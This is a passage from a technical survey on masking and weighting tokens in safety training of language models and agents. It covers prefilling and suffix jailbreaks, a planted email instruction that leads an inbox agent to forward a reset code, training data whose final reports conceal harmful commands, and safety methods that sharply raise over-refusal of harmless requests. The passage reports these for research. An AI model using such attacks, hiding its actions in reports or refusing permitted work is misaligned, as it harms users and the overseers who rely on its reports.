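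Wang and colleagues then tried to separate toxic comments from harmless ones using only the models' internal states. This worked better for the masked model than for one trained on all the Reddit text without a mask, and the masked model also wrote less toxic text. Training on only the harmless Reddit sentences did not improve recognition, so the improvement came from the toxic text in the context.

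In smaller runs, the masked model's own writing still became somewhat more toxic as the amount of toxic text increased, though much less so than under ordinary training. An agent also needs to do more than recognize harm. The fine-tuned agents that Hahm and colleagues studied still seemed to represent harm internally while carrying out harmful tasks.

### Does the model keep making the mistake?

*Small Language Model Can Self-correct* (2024), an early paper to use this mask, argues against training a model to write a wrong answer and then correct it, because the aim is to correct errors the model makes without being trained to. Masking the wrong answer means the model is no longer directly trained to write it. But the model may still learn that corrections follow mistakes, and keep making the mistakes.

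Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested a stronger form of this worry with computer-generated maths problems. They inserted wrong steps into the solutions, each followed immediately by its correction, and pretrained models on them without a mask. Even when about half of the solution steps had an error inserted, the models seldom wrote wrong steps. They were also more accurate than models trained on the same amount of error-free text, and masking the errors proved unnecessary.

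This probably worked because the errors were random. If a right step appears half the time and ten different wrong steps share the other half equally, the right step is still ten times as likely as any one of them. In a safety dataset, the same error can recur. If every trajectory contains the same forwarding call followed by an apology, an unmasked loss makes that call the most likely action, so the mask matters much more.

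In the same study, Ye and colleagues tried to add error correction to a model already pretrained on error-free maths. Fine-tuning a small add-on with corrected mistakes did not significantly improve accuracy, with or without a mask, but training all the weights did, given enough data. Detecting errors was far easier, and the model did so with over 99% accuracy after an update to very few weights. An agent might therefore represent an unsafe step as wrong well before it can reliably correct it.

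Masked training can also make the unwanted text rarer. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo on answers to questions about invented authors and tried to keep it from writing the authors' names. They masked the names in one version and penalised them in another with the loss $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the name token.

| Training | Answers that contain an author's name | Fully correct answers |
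|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% |
| Loss on every token | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| Names masked | 4.1% | 20.8% |
| Names penalised | 1.5% | 22.3% |

The masked model used names far less than the untrained one, although no name token counted toward its loss. This is probably because many answers open with a name. When those names are masked, the opening words that still count toward the loss are ones such as "she" and "his", so the model learns to start with those. A mask can therefore make a mistake rarer if other supervised text provides an alternative at the same kind of position. For the inbox agent, that means adding demonstrations that decline a planted instruction straight away, as well as ones that first go wrong and then recover. The table also shows that both versions answered fewer questions correctly than the model with ordinary training.

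The penalty directly discourages the mistake. If the model gives the opening token of the forwarding call a probability of 0.30, ordinary cross-entropy pushes that token's raw score up with strength 0.70, a mask applies no push, and the penalty pushes the score down with strength 0.30. The penalty's push weakens as the token becomes less likely. But wrong labels do more harm with the penalty than with a mask. In the toxicity experiment, Wang and colleagues penalised only definitely toxic sentences, because penalising the doubtful ones slightly damaged the model. Even so, the penalised model predicted harmless Reddit text somewhat worse than the masked model did.

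If every example in a dataset contains a mistake, the model may also learn to "correct" steps that were right. An inbox agent trained this way might start forwarding an email as the user asked, then stop and refuse. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) guards against this in reasoning models by including examples whose first answer is correct. In those examples, the loss covers a critique that confirms the answer and a marker that ends the response. When the first answer is wrong, the loss excludes it and the example continues with a revision.

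### Which tokens are unsafe?

This kind of mask needs a label for every step, and missed unsafe steps and false alarms both do harm. If a labeller catches 90% of the 1,000 unsafe calls in a dataset, the model is still trained to imitate the other 100. A false alarm removes a good step from the loss.

Software errors are fairly easy to label. Tao and colleagues search the terminal output for error messages, ignoring errors that arise when the agent reproduces a bug or runs tests. *Let It Flow* (2025) also uses execution feedback to mask failed turns. Neither approach would catch the forwarding call, because the mail server returns a confirmation instead of an error.

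Tao and colleagues encountered another form of this problem, in which their teacher model sometimes searched a project's version history for the official fix instead of working it out. Those commands can run without errors, so the mask does not protect against them. The researchers instead removed the history that revealed the fix from the environment.

Labelling harm therefore takes judgement, usually from another model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their teacher's reflections and corrections are not always appropriate, and they excluded trajectories with many mistakes. Mao and colleagues' method masks all of the original reasoning and trains only on what comes after, so it doesn't need labels precise enough to identify the exact token where the reasoning went wrong. However, it also doesn't train on any of the original reasoning that was sound.

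Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, score individual tokens automatically. They train one reference model on harmful answers and another on useful ones, and give each token in a response to prompt $x$ the score

$$S(y_t) = \log p_{\text{harm}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{useful}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

TOSS scores each token by the natural log of its probability under a harmful model divided by its probability under a useful one. A token with probabilities of 0.20 and 0.02 scores 2.3. TOSS then masks the 10% of tokens with the highest scores across the whole dataset. No correction follows the masked tokens, so masking is meant only to stop the model from learning the harmful parts.

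The test dataset mixed 90,000 ordinary examples with 22,000 harmful ones. GPT-4o compared answers from two Llama-3-8B models, one trained on the reduced data and the other on the full dataset. The table shows how often it preferred the first model's answers, so 50% means no difference.

| Left out of training | Anthropic safety test | HEx-PHI safety test | Ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 52.5% | 65.0% | 48.0% |
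| Whole examples, chosen by the earlier method SEAL | 58.2% | 68.8% | 57.4% |
| Tokens with the highest scores | 88.8% | 87.5% | 68.4% |

A simpler rule, masking the first five tokens of every response, also improved safety but made the model worse at ordinary tasks. Those tokens often contain information the model needs for the task, and risky tokens also appear later.

These differences are large, but win rates are relative and don't measure how many harmful answers remain. The harmful reference model also learned from Anthropic's red-teaming data, the same kind of data that supplied the test dataset's harmful examples, which probably made those examples easier to find than unfamiliar kinds of harm would be. The results are also limited to chat. In an agent's trajectory, the same forwarding call can be right or wrong depending on who asked for it, so both reference models would have to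 track where instructions came from.

Imperfect labels may be good enough for other purposes. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing tokens on dangerous subjects during pretraining works better than removing whole documents, and doesn't require perfect labels. But its classifier detects related knowledge, which is a broader target than a single unsafe decision and allows more labeling errors.

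### Deleting a step and masking it

Even perfect labels might not be enough if the harm isn't confined to the labelled steps. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* gives evidence for this and calls the effect phantom transfer. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 1,000 trajectories in which an agent clears an obstacle by harmful means, such as lowering the priority of another service's process. The same model then deleted the harmful steps, their tool outputs and any messages that referred to them. The table shows how often Llama 3.3 70B leaked confidential information in a separate test after fine-tuning on each dataset.

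| Fine-tuning data | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| Trajectories with harmful actions | 24.9% |
| The same trajectories with harmful actions deleted | 24.6% |
| Trajectories written to be harmless from the start | 15.5% |

Deleting the harmful actions made almost no difference. More than half of the increase appears to be a known side effect of fine-tuning on harmless agent tasks. The other nine points apparently come from the steps that survived the filter. The cause could be the wording of those steps or the order of the calls, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. The generating model also matters, since harmless trajectories written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet led to leaks in 11.0% of runs. All the results come from one fine-tuned model and one prompt for the leaking scenario, so the size of the effect could differ with other models or prompts.

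The experiment tested deletion, which removes a step from both the loss and the context, whereas a mask removes it only from the loss. Either way, the remaining steps keep their full weight in the loss, and in this experiment a model instructed to include harmful actions wrote those steps. If they carry the tendency to leak, masking the harmful actions would not remove it either.

Masking the harmful actions in this dataset could do more damage than deleting them, because no correction follows them. The instructions for writing the trajectories asked for a final message that reports success without mentioning the commands that cleared the obstacle. If the harmful step is deleted, that message has nothing to conceal. If the step is masked but stays in the context, training on the message teaches the model to carry on after a harmful action and leave it out of the report. An inbox trajectory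 would have the same problem if it masked the forwarding call but trained the model on a normal summary of the emails. The developer would have to add a correction after the call or mask the summary too.

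## Is it enough to supervise the first tokens or the final decision?

A mask that removes unsafe steps leaves most of a trajectory in the loss, but some developers supervise only the few tokens that seem to determine whether a response is safe. For the inbox agent, these could be the first 10 tokens of each stretch of its own text, which is 50 tokens out of 400, or the 30 tokens of the decision. Training then affects the rest of the agent's text only through the shared parameters.

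Most of the evidence comes from chat and reasoning models without tools. In those models, the first few tokens of a response have a large effect on how the model handles plain harmful requests and a smaller effect on how it handles determined attacks.

### Safety training that reached only the first few tokens

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) prompted interest in opening tokens. It compared older chat models, Llama-2 and Gemma, with their base models and found that the chat models' refusals were very uniform. On a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, the Llama chat model began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time.

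To find out where safety training had changed the models, the researchers took a harmful answer to each request and had both versions of a model predict it token by token. At position $k$ they measured

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{chat}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

where $x$ is the request and $y_{<k}$ is the harmful answer up to that point. The divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower after them. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the base model would.

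They also forced the base models to begin their responses with a refusal. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when its response had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. The models had already learned from ordinary text what follows such words, so safety training could succeed by making the words likely and changing little else. A forced refusal may be less reliable in agents, since Hahm and colleagues' coding agent still completed almost half of the harmful tasks after a forced "I can't".

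Supervising only the first tokens fails when something gets the model past them. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of starting a harmful answer and a 90% chance of finishing one it has started. It completes the answer in 0.9% of ordinary runs, but in 90% of runs where an attacker supplies the start. The Llama chat model gave harmful output 42.1% of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when given the first 40.

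Qi and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. People who write demonstrations don't write refusals that begin with half a harmful answer. In RL, if a model nearly always opens with a refusal, there are almost no harmful openings to penalise.

### Training refusals that start late

Their remedy was to write the missing examples. Each one has a harmful request $x$, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer $h$, and a refusal $r$ that breaks in at that point, often in mid-sentence. The loss is

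$$\mathcal{L} = -\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] - (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

The harmful opening serves only as context and is excluded from the loss, like the masked mistakes in recovery training for agents. In half of the examples $k$ is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal, and in the rest it is a random number from 1 to 100. The second term trains the model on its own earlier answers $y'$ to harmless instructions $x'$ to preserve its normal behaviour. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and 256 harmful examples, this training changed the Llama chat model's results as follows.

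| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised suffix added to the request (GCG), HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| The same attack, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Altered sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| The same attack, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

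The model's win rate on ordinary instructions fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The large drop in the success rate of the first two attacks is unsurprising, because they closely resemble the training examples. The improvement on the other attacks is better evidence that the training generalised, although GCG still succeeded on almost a fifth of the requests. Since the comparison is with the original model, some of the gain may come from extra safety training rather than from refusals that start late.

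The trained model also remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples. In the original model, six gradient steps on such examples had raised the share of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, with the largest changes at the first few tokens. Qi and colleagues separately tried to limit changes at those tokens during later fine-tuning by using a position-wise constraint.

### An eight-token opening for reasoning models

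A reasoning model writes a long train of thought before it answers, so a developer can also put a safe opening at the start of its reasoning. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEPATH*, trained models to start their reasoning about harmful prompts with the phrase "Let's think about safety first". In those examples, the loss applies only to this eight-token phrase, and the training data contains no further reasoning or answer.

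They applied this to two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They used 400 harmful prompts (3,200 supervised tokens) for the 7-billion-parameter model. For the 8-billion-parameter model, they used 40 harmful prompts (320 supervised tokens) plus 40 maths problems with full solutions. Each run took less than five minutes.

| Test | 7B, before and after | 8B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful output, StrongREJECT | 49.2 → 10.4 | 37.3 → 0.0 |
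| Harmful output, BeaverTails | 41.4 → 12.7 | 36.2 → 7.7 |
| PAIR attacks | 66.3 → 27.5 | 95.0 → 26.3 |
| Harmful opening supplied in the reasoning | 26.2 → 18.6 | 18.1 → 8.6 |
| AIME 2024 maths accuracy | 46.7 → 46.7 | 53.3 → 50.0 |
| MATH500 accuracy | 94.8 → 94.4 | 90.4 → 84.0 |

After training with SafeChain, an earlier method that supervises both the reasoning and the answer, the 8B model scored 91.3 on PAIR and 36.7 on AIME. But SafeChain trained for 10,000 steps and SAFEPATH for only 20, on different data, so the gap between the two methods can't be attributed to the number of supervised tokens.

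Two further comparisons show what the eight tokens contribute. Jeung and colleagues trained the 8B model on other openings with the same settings and, separately, inserted the original phrase at the start of the reasoning without any training.

| Opening, 8B model | Harmful output, BeaverTails | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2 | 90.4 | 53.3 |
| "Let's think about safety first", trained | 7.7 | 84.0 | 50.0 |
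| "I think it's a harmful request", trained | 2.7 | 47.6 | 30.0 |
| "I can't answer this question for safety reasons", trained | 2.0 | 75.8 | 36.7 |
| "Let's think about safety first", inserted without training | 20.7 | 80.6 | 53.3 |

The wording matters. The two blunter openings also appeared on harmless maths problems, where the model wrote the phrase and stopped reasoning. The milder phrase appeared there too, 0.22 times per MATH500 problem, but the model carried on and solved the problem. The last row also shows that about half of the safety gain on BeaverTails needed no training, because the model could already continue from such a phrase, as Qi and colleagues' base models could with refusals.

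After training, the phrase also appeared later in the reasoning, at positions that had been excluded from the loss. It occurred 1.7 times per response on StrongREJECT and more than eight times under PAIR attacks. Jeung and colleagues regard this as a useful safety check that the model repeats when attacked. PAIR still succeeded more than a quarter of the time, so the repetition often did not prevent harm.

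### Less favourable replications

Mao and colleagues ran SAFEPATH on three Qwen3 models as a baseline for their own method, following SAFEPATH's published code and settings. The attack score in the table is the average across five safety benchmarks, and lower is better.

| Model | Average attack score | PAIR attacks | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.7 → 24.9 | 81.7 → 42.7 | 77.5 → 67.9 | 97.6 → 94.8 |
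| Qwen3-14B | 36.3 → 24.1 | 68.3 → 50.0 | 77.9 → 70.4 | 97.6 → 78.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.8 → 28.2 | 80.4 → 53.7 | 81.7 → 70.3 | 97.6 → 60.4 |

SAFEPATH still helped, but much less than in the original tests, and the models lost 7 to 11 points on AIME. The 32B model lost 37 points on MATH500, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that unsupervised reasoning stays intact. Mao and colleagues' own method, which masks the original reasoning and supervises a self-check after it, reduced Qwen3-8B's average attack score to 11.5 with no loss on AIME. However, they had an interest in SAFEPATH being a weak baseline, and settings chosen for the R1 models may not suit Qwen3.

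The result does fit the self-jailbreak failure they describe, since an opening about safety strengthens the early recognition of harm, which usually works already.

A second group, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), found less harm to maths performance but more over-refusal. In *First Token Matters*, they also trained Qwen3-8B with SAFEPATH, and its AIME score rose from 40.0 to 43.3, a difference of one problem. The error rate on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, rose from 5.2% to 74.8% on the 8B R1 model, from 13.2% to 54.8% on the 7B model, and only from 1.6% to 9.2% on Qwen3-8B.

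This side effect is unsurprising given the training data. The 7B recipe has no harmless examples, and the only harmless examples in the 8B recipe are maths problems, so neither includes a request to "kill" a computer process that the model should answer.

### Training a single token

Yang and colleagues also studied why openings have so much influence by tracking a refusal signal in the internal states of three R1 models and comparing it with that in ordinary chat models from the same families. The signals were partly aligned while the models read a harmful prompt, but the R1 models' signals dropped sharply at the first generated token. Nearly all the R1 models' responses began with "Okay" or "Alright", including those that went on to refuse.

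The drop may partly reflect a habit of starting to reason, because the 8B model showed it on harmless prompts too. But changing the first token does change the outcome. Forcing the reasoning to begin with the word "Safety" cut the attack success rate on StrongREJECT from 37.4% to 4.5% for the 8B model and from 49.2% to 20.1% for the 7B model. SAFEPATH's full eight-token phrase did no better, at 10.5% and 24.6%.

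SafeToken freezes the whole model and trains one new input vector (4,096 numbers for the 8B model), which the software places right after the prompt. It changes only this opening and learns from the loss on the text that follows, whereas SAFEPATH computes its safety loss on the opening and lets every weight change. SafeToken is an extreme case of the mechanism Wu and colleagues describe, in which the loss on later tokens trains the computation at an earlier position.

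| Model | Method | StrongREJECT | GCG attacks | WildJailbreak attacks | XSTest errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 8B | None | 37.3% | 62.0% | 50.8% | 5.2% |
| R1 8B | SAFEPATH | 2.6% | 6.5% | 0.8% | 74.8% |
| R1 8B | SafeToken | 2.2% | 25.3% | 23.2% | 11.6% |
| R1 7B | None | 49.2% | 64.5% | 52.7% | 13.2% |
| R1 7B | SAFEPATH | 6.4% | 13.0% | 17.6% | 54.8% |
| R1 7B | SafeToken | 4.8% | 16.0% | 24.9% | 37.2% |
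| Qwen3-8B | None | 5.8% | 43.5% | 39.8% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | SAFEPATH | 1.9% | 6.8% | 14.7% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | SafeToken | 0.0% | 8.3% | 16.4% | 11.2% |

The vector's position is essential. When Yang and colleagues trained a vector to go before the prompt instead, the 8B model scored 41.9% on StrongREJECT, slightly worse than with no intervention.

SafeToken handles plain harmful requests well, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it is weak against strong jailbreaks. Their explanation is that these attacks disguise the harm while the model is still reading the prompt, so the model never judges the request to be harmful, and better opening tokens can't correct that. SAFEPATH's 8B model had a near-perfect result on WildJailbreak, but it also did badly on three quarters of the harmless XSTest requests, which makes it a weaker counterexample.

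### Training on the decision alone

A developer could instead put all the loss on the decision at the end of the reasoning. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) tested this on a task that is unrelated to safety but has a similar structure. An assistant follows a group conversation and, at each point, outputs one token to speak or one to stay silent. Speaking is right only about 13% of the time, much as an inbox agent rarely needs to refuse.

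They trained Qwen3-8B, which can answer directly or reason first, in two ways. One put the loss on a decision with no reasoning before it. The other kept the model's own reasoning in the context but masked it from the loss, which applied only to the decision that followed. The table reports macro-F1, which weights speaking and silence equally and has a maximum of 1.

| Training | How the model responds | Macro-F1 | Speaks when it shouldn't | Silent when it should speak |
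|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Directly | 0.096 | 98.9% | 2.6% |
| None | Reasons first | 0.536 | 23.2% | 57.9% |
| Decision only | Directly | 0.620 | 27.6% | 7.9% |
| Decision only | Reasons first | 0.367 | 62.4% | 23.7% |
| Decision after masked reasoning | Reasons first | 0.455 | – | – |

Training on the decision alone gave the best decisions when the model didn't reason. When it did reason, it performed worse than before training, even though the loss excluded all reasoning tokens. This may not happen with every model, since a Qwen3-30B model trained the same way scored 0.562 when it reasoned, up from 0.494 before training.

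When the reasoning was masked from the loss and only the decision was trained, the model still reasoned in about 99% of cases, but its decisions did not improve. Mendi and Bent had used only reasoning that already led to the right decision, because the alternative was to train on explanations written to fit a known answer. This excluded the cases where the model is confidently wrong. In the cases that remain, the model is usually almost certain what to do by the end of its reasoning. If it gives the right token a probability of 0.99, the loss is only 0.01, so there is little left to learn.

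The mix of training examples also mattered. When half of them called for speaking, macro-F1 fell to 0.357, although the model ranked the moments about as well as before. It had mainly become more likely to speak. Similarly, training an inbox agent on a dataset in which half the emails contain attacks could teach it to refuse too often without making it better at spotting attacks.

Mendi and Bent attribute the whole decline to mismatched proportions, but the 0.455 in the table comes from a dataset with the right proportions. That drop could be noise, because the reported rates imply that only 38 of the 400 test moments called for speaking.

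RL on the final decision did no better, with scores of 0.520 and 0.549 under two reward rules. In about 15 of every 16 groups, all eight sampled runs got the same reward, so comparing them gave no training signal. More varied sampling cut this share to about 3 in 16 without raising the scores.

### Keeping a one-word label from being swamped

If neither extreme works well, a developer can supervise everything and keep the long parts from dominating the training. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) does this for a guardrail, a separate model that labels requests as safe or unsafe before they reach the main model. The guardrail, ARBITER, writes short cases for the request being safe and for it being unsafe, then compares them. It then states which case is stronger and outputs a label with the phrases that make the request unsafe.

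The three pieces of reasoning have a budget of 88 tokens, while the label is a single word. Islam and colleagues therefore average the loss within each component first and then add up the components:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{c} \frac{\lambda_c}{n_c} \sum_{t \in c} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of tokens in component $c$ and $\lambda_c$ is the component's weight. Another term, weighted 0.2, pulls the internal representation of the comparison towards that of the correct case.

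Suppose an output has 88 reasoning tokens, one token each for the winner and the label, 5 for the explanation and 15 for formatting. The table leaves out the extra term.

| Component | Share of the loss weight, plain token average | Averaged by component, equal weights | Averaged by component, ARBITER's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 80.0% | 20% | 3.7% |
| Winner | 0.9% | 20% | 18.5% |
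| Label | 0.9% | 20% | 37.0% |
| Explanation | 4.5% | 20% | 37.0% |
| Formatting | 13.6% | 20% | 3.7% |

Islam and colleagues trained each version on three datasets in turn and tested it on all three, which gives nine F1 scores for detecting unsafe requests. The averages are below.

| What the model writes before the label | Plain token average | Averaged by component |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.3 | – |
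| Ordinary reasoning | 69.7 | 78.9 |
| Cases for safe and unsafe, then a comparison | 73.4 | 79.9 |

Under a plain token average, the guardrail performed worse with reasoning than without it. Averaging by component recovered the lost performance. The extra term explains little of this recovery, since removing it lowered the final score by only 0.8 points. The exact weights also mattered little. On validation data, changing them one at a time moved the F1 score between 87.0 and 88.7, and setting them all to 1 gave 88.1.

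However, Islam and colleagues did not apply component averaging to a guardrail without reasoning, whose output also contains a short label among longer explanation and formatting text. The best version with reasoning takes ten times as long per request and scores only 1.6 points higher on average than the one without, so the reasoning may contribute very little.

### Does the unsupervised reasoning do any work?

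All of these methods give the reasoning little or no supervision and rely on it to lead to the right decision anyway, but in ARBITER it sometimes doesn't. Two annotators checked 200 outputs and found that the comparison matched the final label in only about 85% of them, while the winner and the label, both heavily weighted, agreed in 99.5%.

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) asked the same question about four open-weight reasoning models with up to 20 billion parameters. They trained a simple classifier to predict whether the model would eventually refuse, using the model's internal state at the first reasoning token. The classifier's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random refusal above a random compliance, was between 0.84 and 0.95. The text of that token alone was almost useless for predicting refusal.

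This doesn't prove that the model has decided by then. The classifier may partly detect how harmful the request looks, which also predicts refusal. A control based on the first token's text wouldn't reveal that.

In a second, more direct test, they cut each train of thought short and sampled eight final responses from what was left. If a share $q$ of those responses are refusals, the quantity $4q(1-q)$ is 1 when they split evenly and 0 when they all agree. With only the first 20% of the reasoning, its average was already below 0.2 (a 95% to 5% split gives 0.19). The measure compares responses from the same shortened reasoning with each other, so it doesn't show whether they match the response the full reasoning would have produced.

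Ri and colleagues also turned reasoning off. The majority outcome stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and prompt type. Where it changed, no model both complied with fewer harmful requests and refused fewer harmless ones. About 74% of the apparent switches between refusing and complying in the reasoning text came at a point where at least 95% of sampled responses already had the same outcome.

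The safety methods they tested, including SAFEPATH, mostly made the models refuse more requests of all kinds and do even less real deliberation. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' XSTest results.

In *Why2Speak*, by contrast, the reasoning does seem to shape the decision. Before the model reasoned, a classifier on its internal states predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.66, barely better than the 0.63 from the conversation's text. The AUROC stayed near that level through three quarters of the reasoning and rose to 0.98 only at the end. When the model was trained on the decision alone, the AUROC was 0.997 before any reasoning. Keeping only the first half of the reasoning also changed fewer decisions than a control that used neutral filler of the same length, so the content of the reasoning had a modest influence.

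The difference may come from the tasks. A model can recognise a request for bomb-making instructions at once, but judging whether a group has accepted a wrong deadline takes some reasoning. Training can also make later text affect safety, as it did with Qi and colleagues' late refusals and Mao and colleagues' self-checks.

An inbox agent's task resembles the second kind in one respect. The user's request is harmless, and the planted instruction arrives only after the first tool call, so neither a safe opening nor the model's state at the first token can determine whether the agent will follow that instruction. The opening that matters comes right after the agent reads the emails. Supervising that opening alone may not be enough, since Dai and colleagues' agent needed extra loss weight on the start of its stop call as well as on the opening of its reasoning. No experiment seems to have supervised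 only the opening after a tool output and then measured whether the agent still makes the harmful call.

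## What does a KL penalty hold in place, and on which tokens?

A KL penalty is meant to limit the side effects of training by keeping a model's predictions close to those of a frozen reference model. The behaviour it protects can depend on the direction of the divergence, how the software estimates it and which tokens it covers.

### The two directions

For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the next token $v$, the KL divergence from $P$ to $Q$ is

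$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_v P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

The value depends on the order because the first distribution supplies the weights. Suppose the inbox agent can only refuse to forward the reset code or forward it. The reference model refuses with probability 0.9 and the trained model with probability 0.6. From reference to model, the divergence is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.6} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.4} = 0.226$$

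and from model to reference it is

$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.9} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.1} = 0.311$$

Researchers call the first the forward KL and the second the reverse KL. The two differ more when one model gives an option a probability near zero.

| Reference refuses | Trained model refuses | Reference to model | Model to reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.226 | 0.311 |
| 0.90 | 0.999 | 0.367 | 0.100 |
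| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.100 | 0.367 |

Lambert explains the pattern in *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models. The reference-to-model direction penalizes a model for no longer doing something the reference does, and the penalty grows without limit as the model's probability of doing it approaches zero. The model-to-reference direction penalizes a model for doing something the reference would not.

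The second row could describe successful safety training, where the reference model forwards the code a tenth of the time and the trained model almost never does. The third row describes an agent that has learned a dangerous habit. The model-to-reference penalty is over three times as large for the dangerous habit as for the successful training, so it seems the better choice for safety. However, it protects only weakly against over-refusal, because the penalty is just as small when training removes a legitimate tool call.

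### Estimating the divergence from one token

The full divergence needs both models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. RL software often uses only the token that the model sampled. If $r$ is the reference model's probability for that token divided by the trained model's, the three common estimates are

$$K_1 = -\log r, \qquad K_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log r)^2, \qquad K_3 = r - 1 - \log r$$

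The next table applies them to the first example, where the reference refuses with probability 0.9 and the trained model with 0.6. The last column shows how strongly, on average, the penalty pushes up the raw score for refusing when the software differentiates the estimate as part of the loss.

| Measure | Value if the model refuses | Value if it forwards | Average value | Average push towards refusing |
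|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full divergence, model to reference | – | – | 0.311 | 0.430 |
| $K_1$ | −0.405 | 1.386 | 0.311 | 0 |
| $K_2$ | 0.082 | 0.961 | 0.434 | 0.430 |
| $K_3$ | 0.095 | 0.636 | 0.311 | 0.300 |

$K_1$ has the correct average value, but its average gradient is zero because the software treats the sampled token as fixed, when a change to the model would also change which tokens it samples. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) derive the general versions of these results. $K_2$ gives the correct gradient on average, although its value is wrong. $K_3$ has the correct average value, but its gradient is that of the reference-to-model divergence.

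GRPO, the RL algorithm that compares runs of the same task, usually puts $K_3$ in the loss. A developer who uses GRPO may therefore intend a model-to-reference penalty but get a reference-to-model penalty at each token.

The alternative is to subtract the estimate from the reward, as a number that the software doesn't differentiate. $K_1$ then gives the correct gradient on average, if the samples come from the current model. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared these options by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on maths problems. Training was often unstable with $K_1$ in the loss, and it partly or completely collapsed with $K_3$ in the reward. The other two combinations were stable, and $K_1$ in the reward gave higher accuracy than $K_3$ in the loss. At the lowest penalty strength, the relative gain for Qwen was 6% on maths and 19% on science questions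 outside its training domain, and for Llama it was 16% and 4%. The tests measured capability, so it is unknown whether the choice matters as much for safety.

### A reward on every token that the penalty covers

A KL penalty in the reward changes the RL objective to

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau) - \beta\sum_t m_t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}\right]$$

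where $R(\tau)$ is the task reward for the whole run, $\beta$ is the penalty's strength, and $m_t$ is 1 for the tokens the penalty covers and 0 for the rest. Each covered token gets its own small reward of $-\beta$ times the log-ratio. With $\beta = 0.02$, a sampled refusal in the example earns 0.008 and forwarding costs 0.028.

Each of these amounts is small next to a task reward of 1, but they add up over a long run. If the log-ratio averages 0.05 across the inbox agent's 400 tokens, the total penalty is 0.4. Most of that comes from tokens unrelated to the reset code.

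The KL mask $m_t$ is separate from the mask on the task loss, so there are four possibilities for any token.

| Task loss | KL penalty | What acts directly on the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The training target or reward |
| Yes | Yes | The target and the reference model, which may pull in opposite directions |
| No | Yes | The reference model |
| No | No | Nothing, although updates made for other tokens still change it |

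The effect of a KL mask also depends on whether the penalty is in the reward or the loss. In the reward, the penalty on a later token can reduce the credit given to the earlier tokens that led to it. A penalty that covers only the inbox agent's tool calls would then still encourage reasoning that leads to calls that are likely under the reference model. In the loss, the penalty acts directly only on the predictions it covers, and affects the reasoning indirectly through the shared parameters and hidden states.

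When a KL penalty is summed over tokens, long passages contribute most of it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, analyse models that write a solution and then decide whether to stop or try again. Because the solution contributes hundreds of terms to the penalty and the decision very few, they conclude that the penalty constrains how models write solutions much more heavily than how they make decisions.

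For the inbox agent, a divergence of 0.01 at each of 150 reasoning tokens adds up to 1.5, while the first token of the decision adds 0.311. A developer who monitors only the total would therefore see mostly divergence from the reasoning tokens. The penalty still constrains the decision, because its strength per token is the same there as in the reasoning. In Zhao and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, RL improved decisions more than solutions. This result fits their theory but doesn't isolate the effect of the KL term.

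The same problem affects methods that control the total divergence automatically. Lambert describes an early system that raised $\beta$ when the divergence was above a target and lowered it when the divergence was below, by at most 2% per step. This controls how far the model moves overall, but the model could still change a great deal at one decision and little elsewhere.

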